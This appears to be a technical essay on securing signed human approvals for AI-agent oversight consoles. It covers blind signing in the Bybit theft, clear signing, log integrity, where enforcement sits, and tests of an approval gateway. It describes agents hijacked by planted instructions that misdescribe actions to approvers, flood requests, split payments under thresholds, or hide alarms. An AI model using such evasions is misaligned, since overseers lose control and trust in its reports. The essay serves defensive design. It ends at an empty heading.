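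The enforcement point should decide which actions need a signature, much as the shop's server does in Bertocci and Campbell's example. If the web page decided, a hostile script could label a change to the global threshold as low-stakes and send it with an ordinary confirmation.

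## What if the console shows one thing and the key signs another?

Besides mislabeling an action as low-stakes, a hostile script can show the supervisor one action and submit another for signing. On most consoles, the same page builds the payload and displays its contents. An attacker who controls that page can therefore, without having the key, get an honest supervisor to sign an action they haven't seen.

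This is called blind signing. The signer approves a digest, or data they can't read, and relies on some other screen to explain it. The remedy is a trusted display, a screen whose contents the attacker can't alter. Whether a screen qualifies depends on the attacker. A hostile script on the laptop can't alter a push message on the supervisor's phone, but an intruder on the server that writes the message can.

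### The Bybit theft

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, lost about 1.5 billion dollars through blind signing on 21 February 2025, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the money was in a smart contract that released funds only after at least three people had signed. The signers prepared and approved transactions on a website run by Safe, the company that makes the wallet software.

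That night Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, and two other executives had to approve a routine transfer between the company's accounts, according to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article. Zhou signed last. In posts quoted in Kitco's *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers* (2025), he wrote that all the signers had seen the correct destination on a page with Safe's genuine web address. But the message they signed with their keys changed the program that controlled the wallet. Half an hour later, Bybit's chief financial officer called Zhou to say the money was gone.

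Intruders had altered the code that Safe's website sent to browsers. The site worked normally for other customers and swapped the message only when Bybit's signers used this wallet. The forensic firm Sygnia found the altered code on every computer used to start or sign the transaction, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*. The three signers weren't independent checks because they all relied on the same page.

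Zhou signed with a Ledger hardware wallet. According to the Spanish-language news site CriptoNoticias, Zhou said that the device showed a block of code instead of a clear destination, and that he had looked at the code but not in full detail.

A better device would have helped only a little. The wallet used EIP-712 messages, so some hardware wallets could have displayed the named fields. Rivas and colleagues consider the most important change to be in the `operation` field, which went from 0 to 1. When the field is 0, the wallet calls another contract, and when it is 1, the wallet runs another contract's code with its own powers. The attackers used this to replace the wallet's program. The rest of the instruction was in a long string of hexadecimal digits. Even a signer who noticed the 1 might have accepted it, because Bybit had signed a legitimate transaction of the same kind in January.

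The FBI attributed the Bybit theft to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). On the day of the theft, Bybit (2025) announced that an attack had "masked the signing interface". Bybit (2025) later said that two outside forensic firms had found no sign of an intrusion into its own systems. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) published the wallet team's finding that the attackers had got in through a developer's compromised machine, and said that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in Safe's contracts or source code.

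These statements can all be true, because the contracts and the original source code could be sound while the page that reached the signers was not. The attackers bypassed Safe's multi-factor login by using active access tokens for its Amazon cloud account, according to CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack*. The tokens stolen from Safe therefore led to three genuine signatures at Bybit.

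Bybit also received some of the blame. Rivas and colleagues criticise the signers for trusting the page, and the exchange for using a more complex wallet than it needed. An executive at Ledger, which sells a competing product, told the New York Times that Safe's free tool suited hobbyists better than exchanges. Zhou regretted not strengthening Bybit's defences sooner.

### What this means for a console with short messages

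The messages that supervisors sign for an oversight console can be much easier to read than Bybit's. If a supervisor meant to resume an agent but the hardware wallet's screen showed a threshold change, they would have a good chance of noticing. Rivas and colleagues think that a contract built only for the transfers Bybit needed, with readable typed messages, might have prevented the theft. An oversight console needs perhaps a dozen kinds of action, so its developers can build such a contract.

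But a short message isn't always readable. The payload may identify an agent by a 42-character address, and a hostile page can label another agent's address as agent 7's. In *AgentCity*, the general procedure for override actions has a 32-byte target and puts the details in a field called `parameters`, which can hold any data. If a developer copied that layout into the signed message, supervisors would see the same kind of hexadecimal string that Bybit's signers saw. Each action should instead have its own payload type with named fields. No payload should authorize running arbitrary code, because a signer can't tell from a few fields what the code will do.

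Signatures still limited the attackers in the Bybit theft, who controlled the page but had to wait for a scheduled transfer and for three people to approve it. Bybit noticed its loss within half an hour because the money was visibly missing, but a loosened safety threshold could go unnoticed for weeks.

### Clear signing

With clear signing, the signing device decodes the message itself and shows the action in plain language. In *ERC-7730*, Castillo, Rein and colleagues (2024) define a descriptor, a file that tells a wallet how to do this. They point out that EIP-712's types aren't enough, because the same number could be a date, a percentage or an amount of money, and developers often choose message names that mean little to anyone else.

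A descriptor lists the contracts and blockchains it applies to, and the wallet must check these before using it. It also contains readable names for coded values, a short statement of the action's purpose, and a label and format for each field. For the threshold change, it could have this effect:

| Field | Without a descriptor | With a descriptor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the message | ConstitutionalParameterUpdate | Change a safety setting |
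| `paramId` | 64 hexadecimal digits | Setting: anomaly threshold |
| `newValue` | 5 | New value (higher is looser): 5 |
| `timestamp` | 1773306000 | Requested: 12 March 2026, 09:00 UTC |
| `missionScope` | GLOBAL | Applies to: GLOBAL |
| `justification` | 64 hexadecimal digits | Still 64 hexadecimal digits |

Ledger proposed the format in February 2024. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) announced on 12 May 2026 that the Ethereum Foundation was taking responsibility for the public registry of descriptors. That month, the research firm Four Pillars counted 346 descriptors from 44 blockchain services, which covered only a small fraction of the contracts in active use. *ERC-7730* was still a draft in November 2026.

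According to Trezor's *Clear Signing*, four of the company's hardware wallet models now decode messages on their own screens. If a contract has no descriptor in the registry, the device falls back to blind signing with a warning. Users may see both kinds of screen in one session, so they could get used to approving messages they can't read.

An organisation that runs its own console can write its own descriptors, so coverage is less of a problem. Deciding who checks them is harder. Ledger explains that clear signing never modifies the transaction, which means the signature doesn't cover the description. If a descriptor labelled the anomaly threshold "log retention", a supervisor could produce a valid signature for the wrong change.

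Independent reviewers can vouch for a descriptor with a signed attestation, and each wallet maker decides which reviewers to trust. Four Pillars notes that reviewers have no explicit incentive to do this work. Kampela's *Onchain Clear Signing* proposes putting the descriptions on the blockchain instead, so users don't have to trust a third party.

Four Pillars thinks clear signing could have blocked the Bybit theft if the hardware wallets had shown that the transaction would replace the wallet's program and the signers had read this. But the attackers had written the contract that the transaction used, so an honest descriptor for it probably wouldn't have existed. A warning about an unknown contract seems more realistic. Clear signing in a browser wallet would have been weaker still, because an attacker who controls the computer may be able to change what that wallet displays.

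### Describing the exact bytes, and using a second screen

A standard passkey signs a challenge without displaying it, so the supervisor has to read the action somewhere else. Schrock, whose receipt format relies on passkeys, calls a misleading display the most serious risk in the protocol and admits that "cryptography cannot prove the rendering was faithful". The July 2026 draft requires three measures, two of them only for high-value actions.

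As a basic measure, the signing software must build the description it displays from the exact bytes it hashes, not from a description that arrives separately. This stops a server or agent from showing the signer "Resume agent 7" while supplying a payload that does something else. It doesn't help if the signing software itself is compromised, as the web page was in the Bybit hack.

For high-value actions, the organisation must also register the display template as part of its rules. The signed message already includes a digest of those rules, so the signature covers the template, whereas it does not cover an *ERC-7730* descriptor. Nobody can then change a label unnoticed. But the digest only identifies the template that the software should have used, and a hostile page can display something else.

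For the most valuable actions, a second screen must also show the important details, in text from a party that doesn't run the approval service. For example, the enforcement point could send "Anomaly threshold from 2 to 5, all missions" to the supervisor's phone over a separate channel. This can expose a hostile page if the supervisor reads the message and the attacker doesn't control both screens.

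Checking a transaction in a second program doesn't help if both programs run on the same infected computer. According to Four Pillars, developers at Radiant Capital, a lending service, checked a transaction on Safe's site and in a separate simulation tool, and it looked normal in both. But malicious software on a developer's machine was intercepting the data, and the hardware wallets received an order that gave the attackers control of Radiant's lending contracts.

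A contributor to *Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions*, an online discussion among Ethereum researchers, suggests that a hardware wallet could show a QR code of the data it is about to sign. A second device could scan the code and translate it, so its data would come from the wallet and not from a laptop that may be infected.

Schrock adds that the receipt contains the full action the supervisor signed. This proves what the supervisor signed, but not what the page displayed, so Schrock goes too far in claiming that anyone can later prove a difference between what the supervisor saw and what the system did. A supervisor who says the page showed something else may have no evidence. At Bybit, investigators could confirm the signers' account because the altered code was still on the signers' computers. The operator of a second screen could provide similar evidence by keeping a copy of each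 message it sends.

Elsewhere Schrock says, more carefully, that the company running the approval service can't forge an approver's signature but may still obtain one by deception, unless approvers have an independent display and the company doesn't control the list of keys.

Schrock's design also lets the agent send the supervisor a reason for its request, in up to 280 characters, such as "Exceeds my single-action limit". An attacker who has hijacked the agent can write this text, so the signing software must show it without links or formatting, label it as unverified and keep it apart from the description of the action. If several people have to approve, they must all receive the same reason. Otherwise, a dishonest approval service could tell one approver that the change is urgent and another that it is only a test.

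### Comparing digests

If a device can show only a digest, the signer can calculate the expected digest on another computer and compare the two. *ERC-8213* would standardise how wallets display digests for this purpose. The security firm Cyfrin, which wrote the proposal, presents it as a fallback for messages that *ERC-7730* can't describe, such as those for new contracts.

Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) rejects this kind of checking as unrealistic for most users, because checking each transaction takes several minutes and requires a second computer. Five trained signers could probably do it for a console that handles a few high-risk actions a month.

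If signers copy the whole payload from the console to the second computer, a hostile page will give them the malicious one and the digests will match. They can copy the nonce and timestamp, but should enter the agent, setting and new value themselves. Alternatively, they can copy the whole payload, decode it on the second computer and read the fields there.

They also have to compare all 64 digits. If they check only the first four and the last four, an attacker can keep changing the justification text, which changes the digest, until those eight digits match. That takes about 4.3 billion attempts on average, which a modern graphics card can make within minutes.

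### When the view itself is false

Even a perfect display of the payload only lets supervisors check that they are signing what they intend. It doesn't help if they have been misled about what the agent did. Suppose the invoice agent follows a hidden instruction and tries to change a supplier's bank details, and an intruder removes that call from the log on the screen. The supervisor sees some messy invoices and decides to resume the agent. The hardware wallet shows "Resume agent 7", which is what the supervisor wants to do.

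Hiding an alarm is even simpler because no signature is involved. The supervisor does nothing if the console shows a healthy agent when the guard has raised a warning.

Adding a digest of the log to the signed payload wouldn't solve this. The enforcement point could check that the digest matches the current log, but a hostile page could insert the correct digest and still show the supervisor a false log.

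The log therefore needs its own protection, starting where the events occur. The guard can sign each entry with a key that the console doesn't have, so the console can't change an entry or invent one. The console could still leave entries out, so each entry can also include a number and the digest of the previous entry. If entry 1,042 is missing, the digest in entry 1,043 won't match entry 1,041.

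Missing entries at the end are harder to notice, because a log cut off after entry 1,041 looks the same as one where nothing happened after that entry. The guard can sign a short status message every minute that gives the time and the number of the latest entry. If the messages stop, or the number is higher than that of the last entry on the screen, something is wrong.

If the guard records an agent's own account of its work, the signature on that log entry shows only that the guard received the account, not that the account is true. The log should therefore record the tool calls themselves, ideally as reported by the systems that received them.

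### Digests on a public ledger

Whoever runs the log could also keep two versions, one for the supervisors and one for the auditors, and sign both. Each version would pass every check when checked on its own. To detect this, Schrock recommends that independent witnesses sign the log's checkpoints, which are digests of the whole log at a given moment, or that separate operators exchange checkpoints and compare them.

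Publishing the digests on a blockchain has a similar effect, because supervisors and auditors can check their copies against the same public value. *AgentCity* does this for its larger records. It also copies the most serious events, such as freezes and emergency stops, to storage that the adjudicators control.

Publishing each digest costs money, so *AgentCity* has a cheaper mode that publishes them only at intervals. An intruder who controls the intermediate software can change the record until the next digest is published. In one of the specification's examples, an agent finishes a task every five seconds and the system publishes a digest every ten, which leaves two tasks exposed at a time. In a larger example with a digest every minute, 30 tasks are exposed.

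A published digest reveals later changes to a record, but it can't show that the record was complete or correct when the system published the digest.

### Checking the state through an independent reader

Signatures and digests should be checked by an independent reader, a separate program on another machine, because a console page that hides an alarm can also display "log verified". The reader gets the agents' state directly from the enforcement point, compares the log with the published digests and reports to the supervisor over another channel. Before the supervisor resumes the invoice agent, the reader might send a message to their phone: "Agent 7 frozen at 14:02 after 41 calls. One call tried to change bank details."

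The reader should also raise alarms itself. A supervisor whose console looks normal has no reason to consult a second source.

*AgentCity* has an automatic check of this kind. At certain points in a mission, it compares the agents' own record of completed tasks with the blockchain record, and suspends the mission if they differ. The suspension doesn't depend on what anybody sees. But the system notifies the adjudicators through the Logging Hub, which an intruder may have falsified, so the warning should also go out by another route.

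The reader helps only if it doesn't share the console's weak points. It should run under a different cloud account, with different administrators. If it reads a blockchain, it should use its own copy or compare data from several providers, because a single provider serving both the reader and the console could give both the same false data.

Two views will sometimes disagree for innocent reasons, such as the console being a few seconds behind. Supervisors need a rule for such cases, and the safest is probably to leave a frozen agent frozen until the views agree. An attacker who controls one view could then delay a resume order, but would need to falsify both views to trick a supervisor into signing the order.

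## Where must the signature be checked?

A signature protects an action only if the component that performs the action won't run without it. If the program that restarts agents doesn't check for a signature, an intruder can tell it to restart the invoice agent. The supervisor then has little control over that agent, even after reading an accurate log and signing exactly the right order on a trustworthy device.

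*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for security. One of them, complete mediation, says that "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The paper describes protection as a wall around each object, with a door and a guard at the door. On an oversight console, the signature check is the guard, and much of the work is finding other ways to act that bypass it.

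### Four places to put the check

Different components carry out different orders. An agent's runtime, the program that runs it step by step, freezes or resumes the agent, and the automatic guard applies a new threshold. An order usually passes through several other programs before reaching the component that carries it out, and a developer could check the signature in any of them.

A check in the browser is the weakest. The page could keep the resume button grey until the supervisor's key has signed, which helps prevent mistakes. But someone with a copied cookie can bypass the page and send the request to the server with their own software.

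A check on the console server stops that request. When a request passes the check, the server typically sends the runtime a plain order, such as "resume agent 7", with a credential that identifies the server. The runtime never receives the signature, so an intruder on the server, or anyone who copies the server's credential, can send the same order without one.

A gateway is a separate program between the console and the runtime. If the gateway checks the signature, an attacker can't command the runtime just by breaking into the console server. But the gateway sends commands with its own credential, so an attacker who breaks into the gateway still can. Ideally, the gateway runs on a machine that does less than the console server and that fewer people can log in to.

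The runtime itself can also check the signature. The console and gateway then only deliver the message. An intruder on either one can delay or discard it but can't forge a new one.

*AgentCity* shows how easily the check can end up in the wrong place. At first, the Override Panel's software enforced the rule against one adjudicator making too many similar decisions in a row. Ruan and Zhang then moved enforcement into the contracts for three functions, including the one that unfreezes an agent. The contract checks for conflicts of interest when settings are changed, but the text assigns that check to the panel for other override actions. If that means the panel's software, an adjudicator with a conflict could skip the check by sending a signed order straight to the contract.

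### Who can bypass each kind of check

Schrock divides systems that use signed approvals into three classes, according to where they enforce them. The classes fit the four places roughly as follows:

| Where the check happens | Who can bypass it | Schrock's class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the browser | Anyone who can send the server a request in the supervisor's session | None |
| On the console server | Whoever controls the server or copies its credential | Gated middleware at best |
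| In a gateway | Whoever can change its code, copy its credential or reach the executing system another way | Gated middleware |
| In the executing system | Whoever controls that system | Verified execution |
| Nowhere, though the system keeps signed records | Anyone who can order the action | Evidence only |

In verified execution, the executing system checks both the approval and its own current permissions and rules, so it can reject a validly signed request. For example, if a colleague has triggered an emergency stop since the supervisor signed, the runtime should not resume the agent.

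Gated middleware gives strong protection against an agent's mistakes and against hidden instructions in what the agent reads, according to Schrock, but an operator who can change the code can bypass it. For some actions, many companies probably can't do better. They can't add a signature check to their bank's payment system, for example, but they can make sure that only the gateway has the credential for it.

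If signatures serve only as evidence, actions go ahead whether or not anyone has signed. Saltzer and Schroeder compare such mechanisms to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get in, but the owner will see the damage. They add that the comparison often fails for computers, because a clever intruder can undo the traces. An intruder who resumes an agent without a signature also leaves no receipt, so an auditor would need a separate list of everything the system did and would have to look for actions without receipts.

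Schrock requires every receipt to state its class, and forbids companies from advertising a stronger class than the one they use. The reference software doesn't state the class yet, and the sample receipt has no field for it. The company would also be stating the class itself, and a supervisor's signature can't confirm that the statement is true. An auditor could learn more by safely testing whether the executing system rejects an unsigned order sent directly to it.

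### Restarts, backups and remembered answers

Complete mediation also applies when a system isn't running normally. Saltzer and Schroeder mention initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and on a console each can become a way to act without a signature.

Suppose the machine that runs the invoice agent crashes. When it restarts, a script launches every agent on its list, including the frozen one. This has the same effect as a resume order, but nobody has signed anything. The runtime should therefore look up each agent's state before starting it, and leave the agent stopped if it finds no record.

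Leaving it stopped follows another of the eight principles, fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses access unless it has a reason to allow it. A mistake in such a system usually blocks something legitimate, which people notice quickly. If a system allows everything not on a blocklist, a mistake lets through something it should have blocked, and perhaps nobody notices.

Restoring a backup is more dangerous than restarting, because last night's copy of the database doesn't contain this morning's freeze. It may also bring back a loosened threshold or a signer whose key the company has since cancelled. If the database also holds the record of used approvals, the restore erases today's entries, and those approvals work again until they expire. After a restore, the agents should stay stopped until someone has compared the restored state with the log of signed orders.

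Maintenance tools need the same attention. Developers often build a test mode that skips the signature check, and an intruder who finds that mode on the live system can act without a signing key.

Saltzer and Schroeder also advise scepticism towards systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. A gateway that downloads the list of signers once an hour could accept a stolen key for up to an hour after the company cancels it. Reusing a result makes sense for a file that a program reads thousands of times a second, but supervisors sign far less often, so the gateway has time to look up the list for every signature.

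### Comparing the action at the moment of use

Even a check in the right place can approve the wrong action if it happens too early. The supervisor might sign "resume agent 7" when the agent's next step is a payment of €900. Someone with access to the task queue could then change the amount to €9,000. The signature would still be valid because the signed message does not include the payment.

The enforcement point therefore has to start from the action it is about to run:

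1. It rebuilds the complete action from the values it will actually use, after all other programs have finished changing them.
2. It puts the action into the agreed fixed format and computes its digest.
3. It compares this digest with the signed one, and checks the signature, the signer, the expiry and the rules now in force.
4. It marks the approval as used.
5. It runs exactly the action it rebuilt.

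If the digests differ, the enforcement point refuses, and somebody has to sign the new version. This is a practical concern because *Loopjacking* (Kumar, 2026) found released agent products that ran something other than what a person had approved.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, describes a gate for agents' tool calls that works in much this way. It sits at the last point before a call takes effect. The gate ties each permission to the exact action, the account that will run it, the version of the rules and the state of the target system. For example, a permission to change a program's code applies to only one version of that code. In 400 trial coding tasks, no call passed the gate without matching authority, although the agents completed only 231 of the tasks safely. The results apply only to calls that go through the gate, so Santos-Grueiro requires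 developers to block every other path or route it through the gate too.

An order to resume an agent could likewise include a digest of the agent's next step. If someone changed the €900 to €9,000, the signature would no longer match. An order to freeze an agent should contain less, because it has to work whatever the agent is doing. Tying it to the agent's current step would only add reasons to reject an urgent order.

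The fourth step should come before the fifth. If the machine crashes between them, the approval has been used up but the action hasn't happened, so the supervisor has to sign again. In the opposite order, a crash could leave the approval unused after the action has happened, and the action could run twice.

Payments and other actions in outside systems are harder because, if the connection to the bank drops, for example, the enforcement point can't determine whether the payment went through. Schrock requires software that follows the format to pass a test showing that it doesn't blindly execute or retry an action after a timeout. The enforcement point should query the bank's system first, and that system should be able to recognise a duplicate.

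A company with enforcement points in two data centres must also decide where to record used approvals. Schrock's July draft said that each approval would work at most once "globally". The August version limits this guarantee to systems that share one record. Without a shared record, each signed order should name the one data centre that may carry it out.

### AgentCity's hybrid mode

The cheaper hybrid mode of *AgentCity*, which publishes digests only at intervals, weakens the enforcement of the rules as well as the log. In the full mode, contracts on the blockchain check each step of a mission. By the specification's estimate, an eight-step mission then needs between 24 and 48 blockchain transactions. Hybrid mode needs about five, which reduces the estimated cost by a factor of about 3.5. For a 100-step mission, the cost falls by a factor of about 21.

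In hybrid mode, the contracts bind the system only at checkpoints. Between checkpoints, ordinary software applies a copy of the contracts' rules from its own memory. An intruder who alters that software can change which program works on which task, or let a task pass a check it should fail. If a supervisor signs a freeze, the same software must also hold the agent back until the next checkpoint.

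The number of steps that can go unaudited is the step rate multiplied by the time between checkpoints. In the specification's smaller example, two steps can go unaudited at 0.2 steps a second with a checkpoint every 10 seconds. The whole mission lasts about 40 seconds, so it has four 10-second gaps between checkpoints.

An agent can do harm within two steps because each step can contain up to 40 tool calls under the default limit. A hijacked invoice agent could change a supplier's bank details and send a payment within one step. The next checkpoint might reveal this but could not reverse the payment.

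The limit of two steps also depends on the difference being noticed at the next checkpoint. According to the text, the automatic comparison with the blockchain record catches any difference at every checkpoint. The pseudocode, however, runs that comparison at only three points in a mission: after the agents have agreed the rules, after they have set up the work, and before the system releases the results. If the pseudocode is taken literally, an altered step could go unnoticed until the work is finished.

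Even then, the comparison might not reveal a false entry. The software that an intruder has altered also sends the checkpoints to the blockchain, so if it writes the same false entry in both records, they will match.

Ruan and Zhang acknowledge part of the problem. They list the integrity of this software between checkpoints as an assumption, and warn that a malicious component could suppress the local copy of a freeze, because both run in the same environment. They don't plan to test this in their experiments. They suggest trusted execution environments as a future remedy. These are protected areas of a processor that can prove which program they are running.

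More frequent checkpoints would shrink the gap but cost more. Adjudicators can change the interval, yet the specification's table of settings doesn't list it or give it a permitted range. At the same rate of work, a ten-minute interval would leave 120 steps unaudited. A better compromise is probably to use hybrid mode for reversible steps and make payments, deletions and external messages wait for the contract's own check.

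### Other ways to change the same state

A freeze or a threshold is in the end a value stored somewhere, and the signed order is only one way to change it. The most important other routes are these:

| Route | What someone could do | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct database access | Edit the entry that marks agent 7 as frozen | Let only the enforcement point write to these entries, and store each value with the signed order behind it |
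| Service credentials | Use a deployment script's or support tool's access to restart the agent | Remove the power to resume agents or loosen limits from every such credential |
| Software updates | Install a version of the enforcement point that doesn't check signatures | Require two people to sign each release, and have the machine reject any other |
| Register of signers | Add their own key | Require several existing signers to approve each change |

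Storing the signed order next to the value lets the guard check the value itself. When it reads a threshold of 5, it also reads the order that set it. If the order is missing or contains a different threshold, the guard returns to the default of 2. Someone with database access could still restore an older signed order, so the guard also needs to keep the number of the latest order somewhere else.

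Kumar excludes attackers who can forge every approval record in a database, because they already control the approvals. Signatures reduce that control, unless the list of valid keys is in the same database.

Service credentials can also undermine a freeze, even if the entry that records it is unchanged. Stopping the runtime doesn't cancel the agent's access to the payment system, and the agent may already have scheduled a payment or passed the task to another agent. Santos-Grueiro counts scheduling and delegation among the things that need authority, and wants developers to test for side routes, such as a helper program that can write files directly. A freeze should therefore also suspend the agent's credentials and scheduled jobs.

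Updates are hard to police because the enforcement point, like any software, sometimes needs them. A small program needs fewer updates. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend keeping protection mechanisms small and simple for another reason. A mistake that lets attackers in doesn't show up in normal use, since ordinary users don't try to break in, so people have to find it by reading the code line by line. They can do this for a short program that only checks and applies orders.

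Some software changes don't look like updates. The guard in *AgentCity* uses two embedding models from outside providers. The setting for replacing the main one is rated only medium risk, although a different model could change what the guard catches as much as a new threshold would. If a provider altered a model without changing its name, the guard could behave differently without any adjudicator signing anything.

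### Why control of the register is as good as a key

The enforcement point identifies supervisors only by the register of signers. An intruder who can add their own key to the register can therefore sign any order without stealing a supervisor's hardware key or PIN.

An intruder who controls the key register can do more damage than one who steals a single key. They can add enough keys to reach a quorum, or remove the honest signers so that nobody can freeze the agent again. If they register their own key under a real supervisor's name, the log will show that supervisor as the signer.

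Protecting the register requires checking who can change it, directly or indirectly. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of finding out whether a user called O'Hara could ever read a file. One has to check whether O'Hara has access, whether O'Hara can change the list of people with access, whether O'Hara can change who controls that list, and so on. On a console, a cloud administrator with no signing key may be able to change the register by resetting the password of the person who maintains it.

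The pseudocode in *AgentCity* lets strangers register as adjudicators, and the design has a second gap of this kind. A senior adjudicator may act alone when too few others are available. The specification lists that person's address as an ordinary setting, rates it as medium risk and allows any valid address. As written, one adjudicator could sign a change that gives this role to their own address.

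The register should have stronger protection than any single action it authorises. Several existing signers should have to approve each new key, and the company should notify everyone on the register through a channel outside the console. A new key should start working only after a day, but suspending a stolen key should take effect at once. In Schrock's design, replacing a key adds a new entry and ends the old one, so even a key added for ten minutes leaves a trace. If only the company that runs the approval service has signed the register, anyone checking an approval should treat the approval as that company's claim, however good the approvers' hardware keys are. The reference software doesn't apply this last rule yet.

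The first entry has no existing signers to approve it. Somebody has to enter the first keys by hand when the system is set up, preferably with the future signers in the room to compare the digests of their keys. The developers should then remove the set-up function from the live system so that nobody can run it again.

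## How has signed approval performed in tests?

Nobody seems to have tested signed orders on an oversight console. The closest evidence comes from agents that pause before a risky action, such as a payment, and wait for approval. Kodathala and colleagues simulated attacks on these approvals, checked their own design with proof software, and examined ten software packages that developers use to run agents.

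The argument for signed approval starts from two-factor login, where a code from a phone adds protection only if someone who has stolen the password can't get the code too. By the same reasoning, an approval protects an agent's action only if an attacker who controls the agent can't produce the approval, and the approval commits to exactly the action that runs.

A "yes" in the agent's own chat fails the first condition because anyone who can write there can answer. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case in which a stranger changed their display name on the chat service Discord to match that of an agent's owner. The agent mistook the stranger for the owner, deleted its own memory and reassigned administrative access. A one-time code fails the second condition because it isn't tied to an action.

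### The gateway and the designs it competed with

The gateway is an enforcement point on a separate machine from the agent. A risky action passes through it like this:

1. The agent sends a tool call to the gateway, and can add an explanation in its own words.
2. The gateway puts the call into a fixed format, computes its digest and consults its policy. If the call needs approval, the agent gets back only a reference number.
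3. The user opens an approval page on their phone. The page comes straight from the gateway, which builds it from the stored call.
4. If the user approves, the phone's passkey signs a challenge that contains the digest.
5. The gateway checks the signature, marks the approval as used and runs the stored call. If the agent has sent different arguments in the meantime, nothing runs.

The approval page, or card, names every recipient in its title and shows hidden characters. The agent's explanation is in a collapsed box labelled as untrusted. Users can tick "allow similar", which lets the agent repeat the action up to a signed limit, but never with a different recipient.

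Kodathala and colleagues compared this with simpler designs, which they built as settings of the same gateway so that each differed only in what it left out:

| Design | What the person does | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat reply | Answers "yes" in the agent's chat | The agent can reach the approval |
| Agent-written card | Approves the agent's own description, outside the chat | The description can be false |
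| Approval of a whole run | Approves with a passkey, but no particular action | The approval fits other actions |
| One-time code | Enters a code | The code fits other actions |
| Payee and amount only | Signs a card that shows just these two | Other details stay hidden |
| Trusted card on the agent's computer | Confirms a card built from the call, without a signature | Fails if an attacker controls the computer |

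They also tested the gateway with no approval step, and with the agent's explanation removed from the card.

### Simulated approvers and scripted attacks

A program played the approver in most of the experiments, and no human subjects took part in any of them. One version of the program compared the whole card with what the user's task required, which is more than any person would manage. Another read only the main fields and missed differences at assumed rates, such as 20 per cent for a changed name in an email address. A careless version approved without reading in 30 per cent of cases, and a trusting one accepted the agent's text as true whenever it was on the screen.

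Kodathala and colleagues ran 27,108 scripted trials of 28 variants of an attack in which the attacker fully controls the agent. They counted an attack as successful only if a mock record of payments, emails and files showed that the harmful action had happened.

Four attacks tested whether an approval stayed tied to the approved action. The agent changed the arguments after approval, reused an approval, applied a standing permission to a new recipient, or swapped the file behind a link. Every attempt succeeded when the approval covered only the run as a whole, and none succeeded against the full gateway. One-time codes also failed to stop any attempt that changed the arguments or swapped the file.

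This is a good check that the gateway works as designed, though the researchers say they expected the outcome.

They also used 609 cases from AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks with planted malicious instructions. Each case pairs an ordinary task with one of 26 such instructions, so the cases are much less varied than their number suggests. The agent requested the malicious action while describing the harmless one. The share of attacks that succeeded depended heavily on the approver:

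| Approver | Agent-written card | Trusted card with the agent's explanation | Trusted card without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compares the card with the task | 54% | 3% | 3% |
| Trusts the agent's text | 54% | 54% | 5% |

The drop from 54 to 3 per cent is therefore a best case. The remaining 3 per cent were actions the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page. The trusted card did not help an approver who believes the agent until the researchers removed the explanation.

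Showing only the payee and amount, the details European payment law requires for online payments, also stopped fewer attacks than showing everything. Even when the agent described its actions honestly, the approver that read only the main fields let through 20 per cent of the AgentDojo attacks, compared with 6 per cent with the full card. A malicious email has no amount to check, and the screen did not show its subject, text or extra recipients.

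Kodathala and colleagues tested a gateway they had built themselves, using a scripted agent that tried one technique per scenario. They acknowledge that an attacker who tried every technique against each design would do better against the simpler designs, and might also get past the gateway.

### Language models as approvers

Some agents already send their approval requests to a language model instead of a person. Kodathala and colleagues therefore tested 15 models from nine companies on 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that looked suspicious. Each model judged every request from the agent's description alone, from the trusted card, and from the card without the agent's explanation. Including repeats, the models made 6,120 decisions.

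The models caught 30 per cent of the attacks from the agent's description and 98 per cent from the card. In one example, the user wanted a report emailed to their boss, and the agent added a blind copy to an attacker's address. All 15 models approved the email when they read the agent's description, which left out the copy, and all 15 refused it when they read the card, which showed both recipients. Unlike the trusting program, the models did about as well whether or not the card included the agent's explanation.

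The card also made the models refuse 16 per cent of the harmless requests, whereas they had refused none from the description. Most of these mistakes arose because the test materials used strings such as `<report placeholder>` in place of real text. Of the 103 wrong refusals, 88 cited a placeholder, and without those the rate would have been about 2 per cent. The placeholders explain little of the improvement in catching attacks, because the models would still have caught 92 per cent of attacks if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder had counted as a miss.

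Detection with the card was lowest, at 88 per cent, for attacks that replaced a detail with a plausible alternative, such as an account number with two digits swapped. Similar attacks are possible on a console, because a false agent number looks as plausible as the right one.

### Where the gateway made no difference

The second device added no measurable protection. A trusted card on the agent's own computer did as well as the phone in 137 of 140 combinations of attack and approver, and in all the AgentDojo tests. The three exceptions arose because only the phone version offered "allow similar". That option protected the approver who reads the main fields, but the careless approver did worse with it, because approving a standing permission unread also approves its later uses. The careless approver let 70 per cent of those attacks through on the phone and 30 per cent on the computer.

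This result is partly due to the set-up. The attacker controlled the agent but never the computer's screen, so the on-screen card was always accurate. Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge this, but defend the phone because it keeps the decision away from a computer that may be compromised, and because its passkey produces a signature that others can check.

Flooding, in which the agent could make up to 30 different malicious requests in one session and needed only one approval, was a more serious failure. Without limits, it always succeeded against the approver who reads the main fields. The gateway's limits allow one waiting card per session and lock the requester out after three refusals. With these limits on, flooding still succeeded 45 to 60 per cent of the time, though these figures are rough because each setting had only 20 trials. Signing offers no protection here because every approval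 was for exactly the action on the card.

Approval also can't stop an action that never reaches the approver. When the policy required approval only for large payments, the agent split $500 into ten payments of $50 and always succeeded. A limit on the total stopped this. In another scenario, the agent falsely claimed that the user had asked it to write to its own memory, and the policy allowed the write without an approval card.

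The gateway still let the simulated users complete all 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, with an average of 0.75 approval requests per task.

### What the proofs assume

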